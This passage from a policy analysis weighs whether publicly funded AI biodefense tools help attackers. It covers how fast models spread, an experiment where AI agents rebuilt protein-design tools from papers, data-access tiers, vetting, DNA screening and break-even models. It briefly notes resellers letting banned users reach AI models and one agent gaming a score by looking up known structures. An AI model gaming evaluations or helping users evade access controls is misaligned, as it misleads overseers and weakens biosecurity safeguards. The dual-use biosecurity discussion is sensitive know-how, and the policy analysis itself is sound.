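A lack of knowledge may also not be what prevents most attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether would-be attackers lacked skill or something else. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, and almost none of these graduates ever try to hurt anyone.

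No one has measured how much publicly funded defensive work would help an attacker. The trials with human participants tested commercial general models, usually comparing them with internet access alone. To measure the effect of a government program, researchers would have to give every participant the best commercial AI and give some of them the publicly funded tool as well.

Public funding could add a little or a lot to what attackers can already do with commercial AI. Suppose that 10 of 100 trained teams could complete a dangerous design task with the internet alone, 30 with commercial AI as well, and 33 with a government-funded tool added to both. AI as a whole would have enabled 23 more teams, but the government-funded tool would account for only three of them. If the government instead released laboratory data that no company had, 60 teams might succeed, 30 of them because of public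 funding and 20 because of commercial AI.

If companies would have produced an equally good tool two years later, the government adds to the danger only by making it available two years sooner. The extra two years would also help defenders, provided that attackers did not get the tool just as quickly.

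## Tests of safeguards: how fast funded work spreads, and what slows it

The best restricted AI models are only a few months ahead of models that anyone can download. Biological tools can spread about as quickly. New laboratory data on viruses is harder to copy because someone has to repeat the experiments. A government that wanted a large biodefense program with little spillover would therefore have to control that data as well as the models, vet the users of its riskiest tools, and spend much of its money on defenses useless to an attacker.

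### How long a lead lasts

The best open-weight general models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, according to an index of many tests from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The lag may be slightly longer for hacking, which is closer to the skills that worry security officials. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

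Nobody seems to have measured the lag this systematically for biological models, but AlphaFold 3 is a useful case. Google DeepMind announced the model, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, in May 2024 and restricted its use. NTI reports that an open competitor with comparable abilities, Boltz-1, appeared six months later and was trained with only a quarter as much computing. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that a consortium led from Columbia University released a closer reconstruction, OpenFold3, in October 2025, and that companies can use it to develop drugs, which DeepMind's terms do not allow.

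The people who copied AlphaFold 3 could draw on DeepMind's detailed published description of its method and a public database containing most of the protein structures DeepMind had used for training. A tool with an unpublished method and private data would probably take longer to copy.

The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to go from genetic sequence to authorization, so a vaccine maker who got a new design tool six months before everyone else could not finish a vaccine before the tool spread. Software defenders can make better use of a short lead. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to a model that was very good at finding software weaknesses, so that they could repair their systems before a wider release. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's choice.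 Even if such early access were dependable, it would give vaccine makers only a head start.

Many developers of biological tools release their work openly rather than try to keep a lead. Of the 57 advanced tools in the survey of 1,107 described earlier, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component, according to Chan and colleagues. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that about 58 percent of the models in Epoch AI's own collection came with open code for running them, 46 percent with their training data, and 23 percent with open weights. The 23 percent figure understates how many models outsiders can obtain, because a skilled person with the code, the data and enough computing can train an equivalent.

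Safeguards are also rare outside the leading language models. Epoch AI found them in 95 percent of those models, but in only 1.4 percent of other biological models. Most of these biological models are probably harmless, so the low figure is less alarming, but it suggests that a funder cannot count on developers to add safeguards without being asked.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

A developer might try to protect a tool by publishing a paper about it but keeping the code and weights private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild a tool from its description. Researchers from the AI Security Institute and SecureBio gave four models the original tool's training data and either the paper or only its abstract. Each agent had 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, without internet access. The researchers compared the rebuilt tool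 with the original on a single measure of performance.

They used three tools of increasing complexity.

- The simplest was a commercial program that designs small molecules, whose code has never been public. All four agents roughly matched its score, at an average cost of about $13 per attempt. But the score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, and there was little room to do badly.
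- ProteinMPNN, a widely used tool from 2022, proposes a protein sequence that should fold into a given shape. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 scored 9.5 percent higher than the original on average. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came within 3 percent of the original on its best attempt. An attempt cost about $19.
- RFdiffusion3, released in 2025, generates new protein structures, and no agent clearly reproduced it. Claude Opus 5 reached 60 percent of the original's score at best, with proteins of an unnaturally uniform kind. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well only because it looked up known structures instead of building a working model.

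The agents may have remembered some of ProteinMPNN's public code from their training. They also aimed for one score, so a rebuilt tool could be worse in ways the test did not measure, and the researchers chose functions that are far simpler than designing a virus. But the experiment does show that keeping a program unpublished offers poor protection when its method is simple and its data is available. Withholding the full paper also made little difference, since Claude Opus 5 still matched ProteinMPNN when it had only the abstract.

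The agents needed training data to do any of this, and the researchers supplied it. A funder that wants to keep a tool restricted therefore has to consider the data too.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Copying a private dataset of laboratory results requires repeating the experiments. For dangerous viruses, that takes trained staff, a high-containment laboratory and a lot of time, none of which an AI agent can supply for $19. The new data from a crash program may therefore matter more for spillover than the models do.

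There is some direct evidence that virus data affects what models can do. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, point out that two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left relevant viral data out of training. But in tests, leaving out dangerous data has not been enough by itself to make an open-weight model safe.

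Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from it. They modeled the name on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open to everyone |
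| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause animal pandemics: which species they infect, whether they could cross between species, and how well they survive outside a host | Confirmed identity, physical security keys, and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
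| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect people: how easily they spread, how ill they make people, and how they resist immunity or drugs | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: what makes a variant more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening of users in advance, inside a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

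The level rises as experiments add information. A list of genomes from sick birds would be BDL-1. Adding measurements of how well each virus attaches to the tissues of different animals would make the dataset BDL-2. Measurements of how well human flu viruses resist antibodies would be BDL-3. Data at the higher levels would be the most useful to vaccine makers, so a biodefense agency would want to pay for it.

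At the two highest levels, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and a model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay on the secure system. British researchers already study patient records in a similar way through a system called OpenSAFELY. Such systems were not designed for training large AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect that versions with enough secure computing would be expensive. They want Congress to pay for a shared one so that small laboratories can comply.

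The levels would apply only to new data, which avoids the Munich participants' main objection to data controls. Although a government can't recall genomes that are already public, it can still decide how to handle data from experiments it hasn't yet funded.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that scientists classify their data before collecting it, under rules written by an independent Pathogen Data Board. The rules would name particular virus families and quantities of data, so that a university committee would not have to guess what counts as dangerous. Scientists would get a decision by a guaranteed date and could appeal it. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories. That requires a law, but a funder like NIH could start with its own grantees.

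One serious weakness of the scheme is that it assumes models need laboratory measurements to learn what makes a virus dangerous. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses reproduce. If future models can learn most of what they need from public genomes, the upper levels will protect much less than their designers hope.

The other weakness is the exemption for emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a large outbreak, because health agencies everywhere need the data quickly. But after a catastrophic outbreak, much of the new money would pay for research on that pathogen. The exemption could therefore release the program's most sensitive data, and nobody could take it back when the outbreak ended. A narrower exemption might work better, letting health agencies publish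 genomes from patients at once but keeping the restrictions on measurements of variants that exist only in a laboratory.

### Vetting users

A funder could also require managed access to the finished tools. In the NTI paper *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four risk levels and distinguish two ways of sharing them. A developer can give users the whole model or let them send requests through an interface that the developer monitors.

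A tool that predicts whether two proteins interact would be at level 1, and anyone could download it. A general foundation model that nobody has checked in a laboratory might be at level 2. Anyone could use it through the interface, but only people with a confirmed affiliation could download it. Level 3 might include a model that designs harmless gene-therapy viruses able to avoid existing immunity. Users would have to identify themselves to send it requests, and would need a good reason to download it. Level 4 might include a model of high-risk pathogens that scientists had improved using data from new experiments. People would need a reason to use it through the interface, and a specific, documented project to download it.

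The checks also become stricter with each level. Level 2 would require only a working email address and a link to a credible institution. For higher levels, the developer might hold a video call, look at an identity document and the person's publications, and finally confirm the project with a colleague or funder.

Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews, case studies and a workshop. Its advice is sensible but untested, though some of its limits are predictable. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had the job, publications and projects to pass all of these checks. Vetting would work better against a stranger with no scientific background, although resellers have already helped banned users reach Anthropic's models. For insiders, the logs are probably more useful than the initial check.

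Managed access also costs money after the research has ended. A university laboratory can quickly put a model on a public website and get credit from its users. If it vets applicants instead, someone must keep answering them after the student who built the model has left. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms that do the vetting. A government could build such a platform into a biodefense program from the beginning. The British AI Biosecurity Lab and OpenAI's Rosalind program could use one.

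### Review before the grant

Funders have the most influence before they pay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) already sets some conditions that would apply to new AI biodefense grants, but they mostly cover the laboratory half of the work.

Suppose a university asks for money to train a model that predicts how a pandemic virus will change, and then to make some of the predicted variants to test the model's predictions. The policy would normally exempt the modeling as purely computational work, but making the variants would need review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the work could make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by weakening a vaccine's effect. If it could, the university must weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single independent body then advises the funding agency,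 within 90 days where practicable.

If the reviewers conclude that the experiment meets the policy's definition of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, no federal agency may fund it. The policy does not ban developing medical countermeasures, but a project to make viruses that escape a vaccine could easily meet the definition, even if its purpose was a better vaccine. A scientist who gets an unexpectedly dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

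An agency can request a faster review for research needed to respond to a declared public health emergency, or for work critical to national security. After a catastrophic outbreak, a large share of applications might qualify, leaving reviewers with the least time for each project when government funding was at its peak. Hiring and training more reviewers beforehand would cost little compared with that funding.

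Under the computational exemption, a project to train the riskiest kind of model on existing data could get a grant without this review, and the policy does not require the developer to restrict the finished model. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor such work and assigned the monitoring to a group of agencies. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed guidance, and they could require applicants to assign the planned model and data a risk level and say who would get access before training begins. This is much easier to agree on before the grant than after a team has built something it wants to publish.

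### Screening DNA orders

A pathogen designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes it, and most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialized companies. In synthesis screening, these companies check whether the customer is legitimate and whether the order resembles something dangerous. These checks apply however the customer got the design, so they can still help after a model has leaked.

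Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was largely voluntary until recently. On November 5, 2026, the White House released a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. According to the Congressional Research Service, recipients of federal life-sciences funding will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. NIST, the federal standards agency, is to write the standards and tests.

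The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by October 2027. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warns that NIST has a lot to do in that time and may not get the money for it, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. Endy still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The policy does not apply to people who work without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the requirement to them. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan biosecurity bill in February 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November.

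Researchers have also found gaps in the screening itself, which the companies have only partly fixed. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological risks, aims for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both customers and orders by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These are still goals, so screening is better thought of as one obstacle among several than as a complete barrier.

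A spending boom could strengthen this obstacle. Suppliers want government-funded customers, so the more the government spends, the more sales a company loses by staying uncertified. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep selling to Americans, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

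### Comparing what governments could buy

Grant conditions reduce spillover from a given project, but the choice of which projects to fund may matter more. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that includes disease monitoring and readiness as well as controls on data, tools and DNA orders. No one has measured how much useful capability leaks to attackers per dollar of each kind of spending, so the comparison below rests on judgment.

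| Investment | Main protection | What could leak | Sensible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and air cleaning | Fewer infections from the first day, for anything that spreads through the air | Almost nothing | Quality standards |
| Wastewater sequencing | Earlier warning, including of unknown pathogens | Little, mainly genomes of viruses already in circulation | Privacy rules and fast sharing with health agencies |
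| Vaccine factories | Faster production once a vaccine exists | Production skills and equipment | Staff checks and a yearly budget |
| Antibody design | Treatment, and temporary protection for people at high risk | Protein-design ability, much of it already on sale | Managed access to the strongest tools; certified DNA suppliers |
| Models that predict viral traits | Vaccines and drugs chosen with future variants in mind | Knowledge of what makes a virus more dangerous | Secure environment; no public weights or sensitive data |

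Masks and air cleaning would work against any airborne pathogen, including a virus that an AI had designed to defeat every existing vaccine. Their effect is also easy to estimate. The concentration of virus that builds up in a room's air is roughly inversely proportional to how fast the air is replaced or cleaned. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of four more changes, the total triples and the concentration falls by about two-thirds.

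Suppose each infected person infects three others, and half of those infections happen in rooms that could have such filters. If infections there fall in proportion to the concentration, total transmission falls by a third, and each person infects two others. The epidemic still grows, but the tenth round of infection is about 58 times smaller than it would be without the filters (2¹⁰ cases for each original one instead of 3¹⁰). Good masks could then bring the number of people each person infects below one, and the epidemic would shrink.

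These figures are based on an optimistic estimate of how many buildings would have filters, and filters help less when people in the same room infect each other at close range. Masks work only if people wear them, and many Americans came to resent doing so during COVID-19. Filters require less effort from the public, but installing them across a country takes years, so a government would have to buy them between outbreaks, when it is least inclined to spend.

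Wastewater sequencing can find an outbreak before doctors do, because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material whether or not they seek care. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratories don't have to decide beforehand which pathogen to look for. If infections double every week, a warning four weeks earlier lets officials start responding when there are one-sixteenth as many cases.

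Sewage is full of unfamiliar but harmless viruses, however, so someone has to judge which new sequences warrant an alarm. A model that predicts viral traits would be very useful for this, but it is also the most dual-use item in the table. Governments might therefore want a few such models even if they spent most of their money on safer items. A small group of analysts could use them inside a secure environment, and nobody else would need the weights.

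Vaccine factories would save many lives if they were ready before a pandemic, and the people working in them would mostly learn how to make medicines in bulk. The spillover depends partly on the type of vaccine. Workers who make mRNA vaccines never have to grow the virus, whereas some older vaccines are made from large quantities of it. The balance of benefits and risks is harder to judge for antibody design. Drug companies already spend heavily on it, so public money adds little to either the benefits or the risks unless it pays for work that companies neglect.

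The share of the budget that goes to a risky item is a poor measure of its danger. A few million dollars' worth of measurements on dangerous viruses could help an attacker more than $10 billion spent on masks and factories would. A program could spend 99 percent of its budget on safe work and still have nearly all of its spillover come from one published dataset.

### What restrictions cost defenders

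Every control described here also slows some people who are trying to help. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The Belfer Center similarly argues that overly broad AI rules could slow American medical innovation.

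The most obvious drawback of safeguards is delay. A 90-day review would use up nearly all of the 100 days in which CEPI hopes to have a vaccine ready. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, NIH already uses committees to protect human genetic data, and scientists complain that these committees can take months to answer a request and sometimes refuse for unclear reasons. Similar delays in getting virus data could lead to more deaths in a fast epidemic.

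Early vetting could avoid much of this delay. Health agencies could approve laboratories and individual scientists before an outbreak, and rehearse the process, so that they could start work on the first day. The agencies would have to renew these approvals regularly because people change jobs. Early vetting would not help scientists who had never expected to work on viruses, as was the case for many useful volunteers during COVID-19.

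Restrictions can also concentrate capability. Teran, who follows biological AI for NTI, notes that companies are building their advantage on private datasets, which could leave the most powerful tools with a few rich organizations. Outsiders would then know less about what those tools can do, which NTI warns could make them harder to govern. Public restrictions could have the same effect if only large companies and national laboratories could afford to comply.

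Checks on whether users are legitimate could hurt poorer countries most. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that these checks favor people at famous institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Outbreaks often begin in those countries, and a scientist there might have the best samples but an unimpressive website. Letting people use a tool through an interface could help, since they would not need expensive computers of their own, but only if a person reviewed unusual applications instead of a filter automatically rejecting them.

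A government that kept its best virus models secret could arouse the same suspicion abroad as Project Jefferson did. Sharing the models with allies would leave fewer countries feeling excluded, and inviting foreign scientists to inspect the program might reassure some of the others. Neither would be easy to arrange in the months after an attack.

These objections are strongest against broad controls. They are much weaker against a rule that covers a few kinds of new virus data and the models trained on it, because most defenders would never need either. Such a rule would hardly affect people who make masks, install filters, run vaccine trials or design ordinary antibodies. It would slow a fairly small group of virologists and modelers, and a government could give them quick decisions and good computers in return.

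## Formal models: when defensive gains outweigh faster diffusion

A biodefense program that spreads dangerous tools can still save lives if it protects people more than it helps attackers. Nobody has measured both effects for a real program, so no model can settle whether a spending boom would be worth it. But simple arithmetic can show how large the defensive gain would have to be, and that a one-year delay can change the answer.

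### Attackers gain first, then defenders

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how an attacker's prospects change when both sides invest more. In one of their examples, an attacker and a defender both search the defender's software for unknown flaws, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed.

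Suppose the software has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to have *A*(1 − *D*/*N*) usable flaws. If there are ten flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 again when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten.

When an attacker and a defender both search little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching mostly creates openings for the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more searching mostly closes those openings. A model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern. A small defending army leaves gaps along the border that a concentrated attacker can break through, but a large enough army can hold the whole line.

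Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a weak point must be able to stop an attack there. With enough money, the defender must be able to cover every weak point. Until then, gaps must remain for an attacker to exploit. An attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, on average five of ten missiles get through, or 50 of a hundred. The ship cannot surround itself with enough interceptors to stop every missile, because they would get in one another's way. Scaling up both the attack and the defense therefore leaves the defender worse off. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work.

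### From software flaws to disease

Most pathogens that infect people have no vaccine, so attackers clearly have gaps to exploit, and defenders might not ever be able to close them all. The software model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest, but an attacker who can engineer variants creates new ones. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an extreme example in which a million different attacks are possible and each defense takes a year to develop, so developing them all takes a million years. This is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because many teams could work at once. Still, defenders who need a separate vaccine for every threat may never reach the stage at which more investment favors them.

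Pathogen-agnostic defenses make that stage easier to reach, because a disease can spread widely by only a few routes, such as air, water, food, touch and insects. A government could hope to protect people at least partly against most of these, which in the model amounts to a much smaller *N*.

Software defenders can also act faster than biological ones. A company can send a fix to every user within hours, while a vaccine has to be manufactured dose by dose and people have to be persuaded to take it. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, expects AI to affect the balance between attackers and defenders more directly in computer security than elsewhere because both sides work entirely with digital systems.

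*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even in software, the hopeful result depends on defenders spending the money. In the example, if the attacker finds all ten flaws and the defender stops after finding five, the attacker has five usable flaws, twice as many as at the worst point of an equal race. A government that paid for design tools after an outbreak and then lost interest in defense could end up in a similar position.

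In 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND listed five asymmetries between attackers and defenders in biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of their work, reports that four of the five favor attackers.

- Pathogens spread by themselves, while vaccines have to go through testing, manufacturing and delivery.
- Making a pathogen costs far less than protecting billions of people from it.
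- Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, as well as the time and place. Defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, but a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.
- Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and open science, because attackers must work in secret.

Four of the asymmetries favor attackers and one favors defenders, but the list does not measure how much each matters, so this count does not show which side has the overall advantage. The fourth is also less absolute than it sounds, since a failed attempt can lead the police to the attacker. The fifth matters a great deal for biodefense spending because it is the defenders' only advantage on the list, and spillover erodes it, as when a program publishes its best tools.

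### A break-even rule

Let the expected harm from outbreaks be 1 unit a year without the program. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, including the many years without a serious outbreak. Suppose spillover raises this harm by a fraction *u*, and the program's defenses then remove a fraction *d* of the total. The yearly harm with the program is

(1 + *u*)(1 − *d*),

and the program helps if this is less than 1, which means that

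*d* > *u*/(1 + *u*).

If spillover raises expected harm by half (*u* = 0.5), the defenses have to remove more than a third of the new total to produce a net reduction. If spillover doubles the harm (*u* = 1), they have to remove more than half. The required fraction, *d*, rises more slowly than *u* because the defenses also reduce the harm that spillover adds.

Here *u* is a share of all expected harm, including harm from natural outbreaks, which spillover does not make more likely, so *u* can be much smaller than the uplift to attackers. If deliberate attacks make up a tenth of the expected harm and the program doubles that tenth, *u* is 0.1, and the defenses need to remove just over 9 percent. If attacks make up half, the same doubling gives a *u* of 0.5.

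The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of the right share. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3.6 percent chance for a non-engineered pathogen. The biological experts' figures were about 10 and 8 percent. Both groups therefore split the risk roughly evenly between engineered and non-engineered pathogens. This split is imperfect for this purpose because an engineered virus can escape by accident and an attacker can use a natural one.

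A single *u* also hides large differences among attackers. Chan and colleagues recommend estimating uplift separately for lone attackers, organized groups, insiders and states. State programs may gain proportionally less because they are already capable, but a small improvement to a well-equipped program could matter more than a large improvement to a beginner. An analyst calculating *u* would have to weight each group's uplift by the harm that group might do.

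### Ten years with invented numbers

The rule assumes that spillover and protection begin at the same time. But others can often copy a tool within months, while a new vaccine has to wait for trials and factories. One reason for the difference, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), is that a defense has to be safe for the people it protects and a weapon does not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Baseline harm is 1 unit a year. The program's spillover begins in year 3 and raises harm by half. Its defenses begin in year 6 and halve the resulting harm. Over ten years, annual harm is 1 for two years, 1.5 for three and 0.75 for five, for a total of 10.25. Without the program the total would be 10, so the program does slightly more harm than good.

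| Invented case | Extra danger starts | Defense starts | Total harm over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | Never | Never | 10 |
| Program | Year 3 | Year 6 | 10.25 |
| Program with faster defense | Year 3 | Year 5 | 9.5 |
| No program, but commercial AI adds the same danger | Year 4 | Never | 13.5 |

The program fails even though its defenses remove half of the harm and the break-even rule requires a third, because the three-year gap raises the requirement to about 53 percent. If the defenses arrive one year sooner, the total falls to 9.5 and the program helps.

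In the last row, commercial AI would have brought the same uplift in year 4 anyway, so harm without the program is 13.5 units. Even the slower program, at 10.25 units, is then much better than no program, because it adds only one year of danger.

The result also depends on the ten-year limit. The slower program adds half a unit a year to the total during the gap and subtracts a quarter of a unit a year afterward, so it breaks even at the end of year 11 and lowers the total from then on. This assumes that the defenses stay funded. If the government lets them lapse after year 8 while the tools stay public, the ten-year total is 11.75. The American record after COVID-19 makes such a lapse a realistic worry.

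### Timing, uplift and what would have spread anyway

Much of the disagreement about biodefense spending comes from different estimates of these numbers. People who expect AI to produce countermeasures within months expect defense to start early and see little danger in the gap, while people who have watched vaccine trials expect it to start later. So far the evidence supports the later estimate for vaccines, but not for masks and air filters that are already in place.

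People also disagree about how much a publicly funded tool would add to what attackers can already do, and a small difference can change the result. If *u* in the slower program were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the ten-year total would be 9.7. Access controls that prevented a fifth of the spillover would therefore make a slightly harmful program slightly helpful, provided they didn't delay the defenses.

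The argument that the tools will spread anyway is strong, but it applies to defenses as well as dangers. Companies that bring the danger in year 4 might also bring the defenses in year 6. Harm would then be 9.75 units without the program and 10.25 with it, because the program would bring the danger forward by a year without making the protection arrive any sooner. Public money is easiest to justify where it produces protection that companies would not, such as filters in schools or vaccines with no commercial market.

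Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, built a much fuller model of a related question. He asked whether the higher incomes and longer lives gained by speeding up all of science by a year justify bringing forward a period in which many more people can engineer viruses.

Assuming civilization survives, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.13 to 0.15 percent of people a year, or 10 million to 12 million people at today's population. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply far fewer deaths, about 170,000 a year according to the superforecasters and 3 million according to the experts. If the dangers would arrive even without faster science, the return on a year of research under the experts' forecasts rises from 227 to 305 times the value of giving the same money to people who earn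 $50,000 a year.

The possibility of human extinction makes the answer much less clear. Under the experts' forecasts, the expected harm of faster science exceeds its expected benefit if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present well-being. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is at least 19,000 years. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to estimate lower risks. But the forecasts are from 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

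His model also highlights that many biodefense tools would help ordinary patients, a benefit the break-even rule leaves out. An antibody-design program that narrowly failed the rule might still be worthwhile if it led to better cancer drugs, although drug companies would probably have developed some of those without it.

### Differential technology development

A government can influence when spillover and protection begin. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommend speeding up technologies that reduce a risk and, where necessary, delaying those that increase it, so that the protection is ready before the danger arrives.

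*Differential Technology Development* describes several kinds of protective technology. Some make a risky technology safer, as better screening does for synthetic DNA. Others, such as seat belts or air filters, reduce the harm without changing its source. A third kind is a substitute that does the same job with less risk. For example, scientists have proposed vaccines that would spread between wild animals, but a vaccine that did not spread could protect the animals without releasing a contagious virus.

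Steady investment can make a substitute competitive sooner, as it did with solar power. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. If the price of air-cleaning equipment fell at the same rate, five doublings would cut it by about two-thirds. A large government order could start that process, and attackers would gain nothing from it.

In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that even military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. He may have been right about the long run, but five years is a long time for a biodefense program. In the invented example, whether the program helps depends on a single year.

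Predicting which technologies will be dangerous is a harder problem. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from what a technology is for. The risk is obvious in an experiment intended to make a virus spread more easily, but a general protein model could be beneficial or harmful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question.

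A single willing funder can start a protective project, whereas stopping a risky technology requires every capable developer to hold back. The working-paper version, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that protective projects can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. For example, a government that cannot recall a public model can still install filters.

### Defensive acceleration

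Defensive acceleration means using advanced AI to strengthen defenses quickly. Supporters often present it as an alternative to restricting AI, which they consider unpopular or impossible. It overlaps with differential technology development but puts less weight on slowing anything down.

Richard Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, supports the idea but thinks that tools which help both sides equally are not enough. He argues that better protein design helps vaccine makers and pathogen makers about equally, leaving in place other asymmetries that favor the attacker. He would prioritize forensic tools that can show whether someone engineered a pathogen and which laboratory it came from. These tools give an attacker no advantage and might deter one who fears retaliation.

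Moulange also complains that scientists release tools meant to speed up vaccine development without asking whether any vaccine maker wants them. In the break-even rule, spillover starts as soon as a tool is published, but *d* stays at zero until a defender uses it. He wants developers to give defenders early prototypes and run randomized trials of how much the tools help them. These trials would provide evidence about *d*, as the trials with beginners do about *u*.

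Funders could estimate the risk from faster diffusion with two questions from Jason Matheny, who runs RAND. Before developing a technology, he would ask how long a rival country would need to turn it into a weapon, and how long a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the early 2000s would need.

The main weakness of defensive acceleration is that a head start of a few months is too short to produce a vaccine. It might be long enough to improve software that detects outbreaks or traces pathogens. The case for defensive acceleration is therefore weakest for the countermeasures its supporters mention most often, such as vaccines.

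### Worse before better

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that the danger will rise first, contrary to some people's case for building superintelligent AI quickly because it might protect humanity from engineered plagues. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI that speeds up biology will bring that knowledge closer, even if it refuses every request from an attacker, because attackers can read the science it advances. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, governments will also have much less time to respond to each new danger.

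The essay concludes that the offense-defense balance is irrelevant here, since the ability to make such a pathogen would rise from about zero in any case. That is true of the ability to make it, but how many people it would kill still depends on their defenses.

A reader replied that the argument assumes AI will speed up dangerous research but not the means of managing it. Early access to a powerful model has already helped software defenders, but that is a weak analogy for anything as slow as vaccination. Another reader made the better point that governments and companies can choose to direct AI toward monitoring and defense instead of speeding up all biology equally.

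The 2022 forecasts fit the idea that risk will rise before it falls. From the experts' answers, Clancy calculated that the yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity was about 0.18 percent before 2030, 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13 percent after that. The superforecasters' figures also rose and then fell, but only slightly, from 0.04 to 0.06 to 0.05 percent. These calculations leave out futures that AI transforms completely, so they don't test the essay's claim about superintelligence.

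Speeding up science may be worthwhile even if danger rises temporarily. If science eventually brings the danger under control, faster progress could shorten the dangerous period, but only if protection speeds up at least as much as the threat does.

### Does the balance ever change much?

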